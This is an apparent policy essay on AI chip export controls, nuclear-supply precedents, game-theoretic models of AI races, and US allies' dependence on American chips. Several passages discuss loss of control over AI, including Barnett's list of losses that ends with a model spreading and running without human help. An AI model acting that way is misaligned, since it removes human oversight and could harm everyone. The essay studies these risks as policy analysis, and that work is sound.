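The proposal assumes that every key supplier is in the United States or a friendly jurisdiction (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea). Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling and domestic production, but replies that existing controls already encourage both and that a self-sufficient rival is years if not decades away. The assumption still mostly holds by volume, since Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But Belfield expects the agency to start without China, which would leave the most likely second supplier outside the agency.

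### A supplier outside the agreement

Even a small second supplier can replace the chips denied to a small buyer. A country that normally takes 1 percent of Nvidia's output could replace those chips with about a quarter of Huawei's output, but a country that takes 10 percent couldn't replace its supply even if Huawei sold it everything. Huawei has shelved exports for now, but Beijing could still decide that helping a particular government justified a slightly worse chip shortage in China.

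Each country the agreement punished would become a potential customer for the outside supplier. Its orders would help pay for new factories and give the supplier less reason to join the agreement.

The nuclear trade is a test of how long such a penalty lasts. The United States built two reactors at Tarapur in western India and agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The United States stopped supplying Tarapur in 1980.

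France took over in 1982. Ten years later the group decided to require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear sites, not only the one that receives the fuel. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* points out that this effectively made joining the NPT a condition of trade. India wouldn't accept it, and France stopped deliveries in 1994. China, which was not yet in the group, sent its first shipment in January 1995, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

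Russia then supplied fuel to Tarapur in 2001, although it was a member of the group. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports that most members had expressed strong concerns beforehand, and that Russia relied on an exception for shipments essential to safety. By the end of 2004 Russia was refusing to send more, citing the group's rules. Its atomic energy chief justified the earlier shipment by saying India had run out of fuel.

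The denial therefore had some effect. India had to find a new supplier three times and apparently ran short at least once, and membership of the group eventually restrained Russia. But India kept its weapons programme and tested again in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from some of its rules, although India had neither joined the NPT nor given up its weapons. The United States had requested the exemption because it by then wanted a closer partnership with India.

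### When the second supplier joins

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had contracts to build two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that, according to people present at the time, China had assured the other members it would sell Pakistan no more power reactors after those two. By 2010 it was preparing to build two more. When members asked about them, Chinese officials gave vague answers, which many took to mean that the old contracts covered the new reactors. The other 45 members couldn't agree on a response.

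*China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang 2023) reports that work on a fifth, much larger reactor began in July 2023. In March 2026, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported that four reactors were running at Chashma and the fifth was under construction. China has long defended its sales to Pakistan by saying that the group's rules allow deals made before China joined.

A chip agreement could avoid part of this problem by listing every existing contract, with quantities and an end date, before a new supplier joined. Exemptions are harder to deal with because members want to make them for friendly countries. China had accepted the Indian exemption while arguing that the same principle should apply to others. Hibbs thinks the American deal with India changed how China and Pakistan saw the rules. He and two colleagues proposed criteria that any country outside the NPT could meet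 to qualify for nuclear trade. If a chip agreement had such criteria from the start, Washington would find it harder to exempt one country and then object when Beijing exempted another.

China's membership would close the largest gap in a chip agreement. If the United States and China both belonged and both made their own chips, they could jointly cut off a third country, but neither could do much to the other by refusing to sell it chips. Scher and Thiergart add that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break the agreement. If either power broke the agreement, the other would need a different response, such as resuming its own training or imposing wider sanctions.

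### How chips differ from reactor fuel

Denying chips can't quickly end a forbidden training run if the violator already has enough of them, because chips, unlike a reactor that needs fuel, keep working after the supply is cut off. Denial mainly makes the violator fall behind.

How far a state denied chips falls behind depends on how fast everyone else's compute grows. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon overtake them. At the recent growth rate, a year without chips would leave a state with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, as calculated earlier, and a second year would leave it with 16 percent. If another supplier provided a quarter of its usual purchases, those figures would be 55 and 37 percent.

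Denying chips works much less well as a penalty under an agreement that slows AI down. Suppose a cap on chip production held compute growth to 10 percent a year. A state cut off for a year would still have 91 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Its old chips would also stay competitive for longer if the agreement restricted research into better ones. Belfield's penalty is therefore much better suited to an agreement that lets development continue under supervision than to a long pause.

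Chips are harder to replace than fuel, at least at first. Tarapur could use uranium from four countries in turn, but a developer that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to adapt its software. This makes the first cut-off more painful, but it also makes the customer less likely to return, because going back means adapting the software again and trusting the supplier not to repeat the cut-off.

A ban on AI chips is harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear fuel because of how companies sell chips. Governments approve nuclear fuel deals, and a shipment to a known reactor attracts attention. Companies sell AI chips by the hundred thousand, often through intermediaries, and a developer can rent them in another country without importing any. Chip sellers also lose revenue when a government forbids a sale, so they have a reason to lobby against the penalty.

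Chips are also easier to control because their owners need continuing support. A vendor can withhold software updates, repairs and spare parts from a cluster it has already sold. The owner can keep running old software and take parts from broken machines, so the cluster would probably decline gradually. The speed of that decline is unclear, and a state that expected a cut-off could stockpile spares.

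### Which losses governments could reverse

If denial works slowly and a second supplier weakens it, governments might want to preserve their options before they need them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how they could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and takes its draft treaty as the model of what restraint would require. The paper identifies 15 ways to lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to undo:

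| Barnett's rating | Losses |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse international verification; states lack the means or will to deter breaches |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production; developers learn to train models across scattered sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the world becomes more divided |
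| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model spreads and runs without human help |

Losses involving knowledge and software are the hardest to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient method, and a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Losses involving hardware are easier to reverse because factories and chips stay visible for longer. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. At the least, governments should send such equipment only to places likely to accept verification later.

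Barnett rates a refusal to accept verification as reversible because leaders can change their minds. Leaders who feared an AI catastrophe might accept inspections, as American and Soviet leaders did for nuclear weapons. Satellite images, power data and supply records could provide some assurance about military sites that a government wouldn't open.

But the rating describes how easily a government could reverse its refusal, and even a reversible refusal can have results that nobody can repair. In Barnett's scheme, refusing verification could directly cause limits on research to fail and dangerous models to appear. If China kept inspectors out of its chip factories for five years and then admitted them, they could count new chips but would still have to find those made in the meantime, and a developer might already have trained a dangerous model.

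Barnett is more optimistic than Iklé about enforcement, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also punish violators. That seems plausible just after a frightening incident, but less so several years into an agreement, when the danger may seem remote and the violator may be an important trading partner. India's exemption, for example, came 34 years after its first nuclear test.

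The paper also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Belfield's claim that chips are hard to stockpile doesn't remove the danger. A stockpile is a poor way to keep up while frontier AI is advancing, but it would serve a state well if everyone else agreed to stop advancing.

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and nobody knows where the points of no return are. The advice on the supply chain comes late for China, which already has chip factories and is expanding them. It applies better to countries that don't yet have any, because preventing a third or fourth independent supply chain would be much easier than getting rid of the second.

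### Do export controls use up their own leverage?

The first argument for using export controls as leverage is that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, which even Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts. Belfield adds that keeping the controls allows them to be used later to support an agreement. A government that let everyone buy chips freely would have to rebuild the licensing system and persuade its allies to join before it could threaten to deny them.

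Chatham House argues that controls alone won't stop China, because smugglers evade them and developers find ways to use less compute. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model more cheaply than its American competitors. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek's models ran well on Nvidia's H20, a less powerful American chip. They don't show that a developer could do without American chips.

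Chatham House is more persuasive about American allies. Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for them to plan, and sovereign AI is growing partly because they are wary of relying on a stack they don't control. The same unpredictability would weaken an agreement that offered chips as a reward. A government that remembers that Washington blocked and then reopened H20 sales in 2025 will doubt any promise of steady supply.

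Huawei's growth under the restrictions suggests that controls use up leverage, though Chatham House doesn't go as far as saying so. Threatening to withhold Nvidia's chips would have put far more pressure on China in 2019 than it does now, when Beijing itself rejects some of them.

Controls already in force also make a poor deterrent. If China can't buy the best American chips however it behaves, Washington can't threaten to cut off access when China breaks an agreement. Washington still has leverage because it can offer to lift the controls as a reward, but that reward loses value as Chinese substitutes improve.

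Chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory are probably the most valuable things the United States and its allies could offer, because China has the most trouble replacing them. Equipment is also what Barnett most wants to keep from spreading. With it, China could expand its own production and later leave the agreement with less to lose. Memory would be a safer reward, since China would need new deliveries for each generation of chips and suppliers could stop them after a breach. Finished chips would be safer still, but China has shown less interest in them.

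Using controls sparingly would slow the loss of leverage but not prevent it, because China wanted domestic chips before the restrictions began. It would also leave China with more compute in the meantime. An American government that expects dangerous models within two or three years has reason to limit Chinese compute now, even if China replaces American chips with its own sooner as a result. One that expects to need a lasting agreement in the 2030s should worry more about what it will still have to offer then.

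The United States has used up much less of its leverage over countries that make no AI chips. Most of them have nowhere else to buy chips in quantity, so the threat of losing supply would still matter to them in a chip agreement. That will change if Huawei resumes its export plans, and it may change sooner if the United States cuts off enough of these countries to give Huawei a market.

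## How the number and closeness of rivals affect safety in a race

The United States uses export controls to stay ahead of China as well as to bargain with it. A longer lead might give American developers time to be careful, but the controls might also make China more willing to take risks. Game theorists have built simple models of such races that help work out when each effect is likely to be stronger.

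### Why a leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

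A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it is too careful the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs in full, and the leader's choice follows from them. The runner-up can win only if its own safety is below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. A challenge therefore pays only if

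s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest level of safety that doesn't invite a challenge:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up loses anyway, but the leader cuts corners in case the runner-up does.

### More rivals, closer rivals and distant ones

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. If µ is 1, n teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lead is one of those gaps, so on average it is 1/(n + 1). When e is also 1, that is the average level of safety too. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

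| Teams | Capabilities known, e = 1 | Capabilities known, e = 0.5 | No capabilities known, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 80% |

Going from two fully hostile teams to four raises the risk from two-thirds to four-fifths. Hostility matters at least as much as the number of teams, since five teams with a hostility level (e) of 0.5 run about the same risk as two with an e of 1.

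These percentages depend on the assumed value of µ, so they aren't forecasts. Setting µ to 1 means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest. If capability mattered twice as much (µ = 2), the risk with two fully hostile teams would fall from 67 to 42 percent.

Extra teams add risk in the known-capability cases only because they make a close contest at the top more likely. Suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and e is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.6 and its score is 0.3. A third team with a capability of 0.2 couldn't reach that score even with no precautions, so the leader can ignore it. A third team at 0.8 would cut the lead to 0.1 and the leader's safety to 0.2.

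Europe and India are like the distant third team, because neither could train frontier models if the United States withheld its chips. More data centres in Europe or India would therefore do little to make the leaders less careful, unless they closed most of the gap or helped the runner-up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) supports this with a different model, in which a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A stronger laggard also holds back if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but may not if they are very hostile.

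Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, though the effect depends on which teams merge. If the leader absorbed the third team, its lead would stay the same or grow, but if the runner-up absorbed it, the lead might shrink. A joint project between the United States and its allies, if feasible, would be a merger of the first kind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and must divide their resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

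That result fits a market whose total resources are fixed. Separate national stacks can add to the total as well as divide it, because China is building factories it might not have built if it could rely on Nvidia. The extra chips could be used for safety work as well as for speed. The model's point about incentives still holds, but its conclusion about dividing a fixed pool doesn't directly apply.

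The effect on safety also depends on which rivals are counted. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The leading American company's closest rival may well be another American company. If rivals differ in hostility, the smallest Δ/e among them limits the leader's safety. Suppose an American rival is 0.05 behind with an e of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an e of 0.5. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25, while the Chinese rival alone would allow 0.6. With these invented numbers, a longer lead over China wouldn't make the leader any safer, but domestic regulation would, and the US government could impose it without a treaty.

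### How chip controls change the lead and hostility

Chip controls affect both parts of Δ/e. They widen the lead by holding back the runner-up, but they may also make the runner-up more afraid of losing, because a victorious United States might keep denying it technology. The inputs in the following table are illustrative, because nobody has measured Δ or e for real countries.

| Situation | Δ | e | Leader's safety |
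|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Controls widen the lead, hostility unchanged | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Controls widen the lead and raise hostility | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| China catches up again, hostility remains | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |

Controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility. Here the lead grows by a third, so the benefit disappears once e passes about 0.67. The last row is the most worrying for American policy because Huawei gained customers as a result of the controls. China may therefore eventually recover the lost ground, and its leaders may still resent the attempt to hold it back.

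The same arithmetic can also support sovereign compute. If China makes its own chips, the American lead may shrink from 0.4 to 0.3. But if China also becomes less afraid of an American cut-off, so that e falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This is more plausible if Chinese leaders mainly fear an embargo than if they fear a rival whose AI gives it overwhelming military power, since their own chips would protect them only from the embargo.

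Another way to reduce hostility is to promise the loser part of the prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which the winner gives a share τ of its gains to agreed causes. If d measures how much the teams dislike those causes, on the same scale as e, the clause multiplies e by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the winner shares half the gains and d is 0.2, e falls from 0.8 to about 0.44. In the third row of the table, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise to share. Bova and colleagues think firms would have strong reasons to find a credible way to commit themselves. Governments would have similar reasons, but no court could make a dominant state keep its promise.

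### What rivals learn about each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safer when the teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether skimping on safety will win it. Two fully hostile teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster without this knowledge, compared with 67 percent if they know everyone's capability.

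More teams make a race safer in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an e of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent. But this happens only when a team gains little by skimping on safety, so the risk is already low.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states may relax if they discover they are far apart or hurry if they discover they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

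This matters for verification, because inspectors who count a country's chips also reveal roughly how capable its AI is. If the United States and China exchanged that information without agreeing on any limits, they might learn that the race was closer than they thought and take more risks. Under an agreement with limits, the same information would also show each side that the other is holding back. Inspections therefore look safer as part of such an agreement than as a confidence-building measure years before one.

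### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

It seems natural to expect that a big enough danger would stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not if everyone suffers equally. The model, which first appeared in December 2025, has two players who could each deploy AGI. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of building it, and S the follower's share of the value. Then

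leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow. Suppose V is 40, π is 0.8, D is 200, I is 10, and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each player would rather deploy first. If D doubles to 400, the losses become 58 and 80, and leading is still better by 22. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. This range widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

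A player who trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AGI would be safe only 70 percent of the time, it loses 60 instead of 40 by following. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more the player then wants to go first. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of several AI companies, who justify joining the race by saying that others would run it less safely.

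The result doesn't depend much on the number of players. Tan expects the catastrophe term to cancel between each pair in a larger race too, so two rivals are enough to create the problem. Sharing the prize would lead the players to wait as long as is best for both, but only if the follower received a large share, about 44 percent in the example.

The weak point is that Tan lets each player choose only between deploying now and letting its rival deploy now, with the same chance of catastrophe either way. If a player could count on nobody deploying, it would lose nothing by waiting, which is better than losing 18. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan points out, waiting does mean survival, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan assumes that an AI race is already under way and that the rival won't stop. An agreement with verification is meant to settle whether a real rival would stop.

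Tan thinks verification would help for a while. A state that could see that its rival was years from AGI would have time for safety work. But as the rival got close, the same information could set off a sprint, and the state that was behind might deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. This is a reason to agree on limits well before anyone nears them.

### When a pause is in each side's interest

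*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In its model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, or to pause and make their work completely safe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. The model therefore describes a delay for safety work better than a permanent ban.

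The main variable is C, the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe victory is worth 1. Unlike in Tan's model, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it may still win, and would then win safely. C therefore affects its decision. For a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation), the formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

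| Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Leader with an 88 percent chance if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.35 |
| Leader pauses and laggard races | Never | C from 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Either both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A big lead makes a pause harder to reach but less dependent on trust. Evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C reaches 1.6, if each trusts the other to pause. With a clear leader, the laggard won't join until C reaches 3.6, because it could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader paused. Above 3.6, however, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so the pause no longer depends on trust.

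This somewhat supports the idea that states with comparable stacks could find restraint easier, but only if they overcome mutual suspicion. Armstrong and colleagues are more optimistic about a long lead because the leader in their model can take as many safety precautions as it can without falling behind, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow only a full pause or a race.

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier, as in the earlier models. If a loser kept 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, evenly matched states could sustain a pause once C reached about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps. If it doubled, the states would pause without needing to trust each other once C passed 2.2, down from 8.9.

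Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite expert letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and describes concern about AI in general. It doesn't show how American or Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the other country. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

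Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a serious but limited AI accident could make a pause more attractive by raising the perceived C. Tan predicts that such an accident would change little unless governments also changed the rewards for winning. Tan's prediction seems more likely if each government is sure that the other will carry on regardless, and less likely if their leaders are already talking and have some way to check on each other.

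### Experiments with people and language models

Two experiments tested how players behave in a simple AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a prize. The winner could then lose everything. This risk grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

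In the planned tests, people did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices. Further analysis linked players' choices to their rival's behaviour. For a player who was level with the rival and had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

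The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

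An August 2026 study, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to as many as five players, but all of them were AI language models. Two small OpenAI models played the larger races, and chose Unsafe this often:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Pham and colleagues found that unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and that the choice of model mattered far more. This is poor evidence against the theory that more rivals mean more risk, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 0.33 points a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 in a group of five. The study also had no matching two-player races, and Pham and colleagues conclude that it can't isolate the effect of group size.

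The models' choices may not have been strategic. Their rate of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, between when the researchers told them to play a very cautious executive and when they told them to play a very risk-seeking one. In a separate test, another small model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

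Even the human experiment is weak evidence of how states would act. Its players couldn't talk, inspect each other or sign an agreement, and an unsafe winner harmed only itself. They chose between two labelled options with known payoffs, whereas governments disagree about what counts as unsafe. A government also isn't a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration has to think about the next election, which may matter more to it than the country's long-term position. The experiment does support the modest claim that people tend to take risks when a rival does, which is one reason to make safe behaviour visible.

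There may not be a race of the kind these models assume. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running as one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and think the idea comes mainly from the United States. They add that China could still start racing if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

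### One dominant power or several

The case for a single dominant power follows from the first model, in which a leader with a long enough lead can be completely safe and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and give up part of it for safety if necessary. He argued that the country could then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

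Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three dangers: the United States might lose it, the competition might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They also question whether the United States would use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intended. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team uses a longer lead for safety because it knows exactly how risky its AI is. A government that thinks the risk is small may use its lead to go faster instead.

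Pursuing dominance is also dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues are themselves unsure of this, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But AI power is harder to measure than missile arsenals, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. Such a crisis could easily start over Taiwan and its chip factories.

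If the United States did achieve a monopoly, whoever controlled it would face fewer restraints. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly could empower a dictator at home as well as protect the country from foreign ones. Several powers, by contrast, could check each other. A state would also have less reason to race if it expected to survive a rival's victory. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be less disastrous, which would lower e in the first model.

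The argument for several powers is therefore mainly about what happens once powerful AI exists, while the race argument is about how states develop it. Judging by these models, several powers would be safer than one only if they had an agreement they could verify, or if losing the race had become much less frightening.

A larger number of capable states also creates a risk that the race models leave out. The models end when the first AI appears, but other states may go on to build their own, and one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each state independently had a 5 percent chance of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10 percent with two states and 19 percent with four. Even a state far behind the leaders adds to this risk if it eventually builds its own AI. Europe and India may make little difference to the race between the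 leaders, but an agreement would need to include them before falling training costs brought dangerous models within their reach.

One compensating benefit of the spread of capability is that more countries can work on making AI safe. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so whoever finds a solution has good reason to share it. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those devices didn't make the owner's missiles slower, but if safe AI takes longer to build, a state in a close race may not use a solution it has.

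## How American allies respond to depending on American chips and models

Most of the countries that could one day join the United States and China at the frontier are American allies or partners. Nearly all train and run AI on American-designed chips, and many of their companies use American models. A decision in Washington can therefore disrupt their plans even when the decision is about something else.

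### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, American controls on AI chips mainly concerned China and a few other countries. In January of that year, in one of its last acts, the Biden administration extended them to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep frontier training in the United States and a small group of allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers:

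| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

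American cloud companies could build freely abroad only if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because it was on course to become the world's third-largest host of data centres.

CSIS describes the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The cap alone wouldn't have done that, because 50,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months on the assumptions used in earlier examples, so a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have attempted such a run. But it would have had no chips left for experiments or customers, and its quota would have stayed the same until the end of 2027 while the world's compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. The rule would therefore have limited these countries'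 ability to keep up more than their ability to train a single strong model.

The tiers also offended friendly governments. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, were in the second tier with Yemen, as were India and Israel. Few of these countries had been serious contenders at the frontier, but CSIS pointed out that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. CSIS thought second-tier countries were less likely to openly defy the United States than to gradually move away from its control, by building a modest technology stack together and relying more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

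The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It complained, among other things, that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-class status. The withdrawal spared India and Poland the caps, but it also removed the closest thing Germany and Japan had to a written promise of chips. Since then, each country's access has depended more on individual licences and deals.

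### Selling the stack and securing its supply

The new administration preferred to sell American AI widely. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. Each package includes chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A country that buys a package gets a working system sooner than if it assembled the parts itself, but it then depends on American companies for almost every layer. The exports also still need any licences American law requires.

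In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group that deals with the supply chain behind that technology. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) describes the group as 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed. Bean cites critics who complain that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico, though the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Canada as a guest.

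India joined the group in February 2026, and in November it signed a further declaration in San Francisco with the seven founders, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the ten countries agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task.

Members have promised little that anyone could check. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they agree to reduce excessive dependencies, to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology, and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines and has no procedure for resolving disputes. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the San Francisco declaration adds five working groups, on innovation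 policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The State Department has announced a $250 million fund, which would buy only about 8,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and compare cargo manifests with customs and shipping records. The project could matter for verification because inspectors would need similar records to follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

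Singapore's experience shows that membership of the group gives little protection from American restrictions. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco declaration, its second, on 15 November 2026. The next day BIS announced the rule on rented compute, which requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore. The rule restricts the technology the group is about, but Singapore got no exemption. American fears of diversion may be justified, and Singapore can still obtain licences.

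In June, 35 countries signed Pax Silica's second text, the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This doesn't legally prevent a signatory from supporting limits on training, but American officials could quote the statement to any country that does.

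### The Fable 5 suspension

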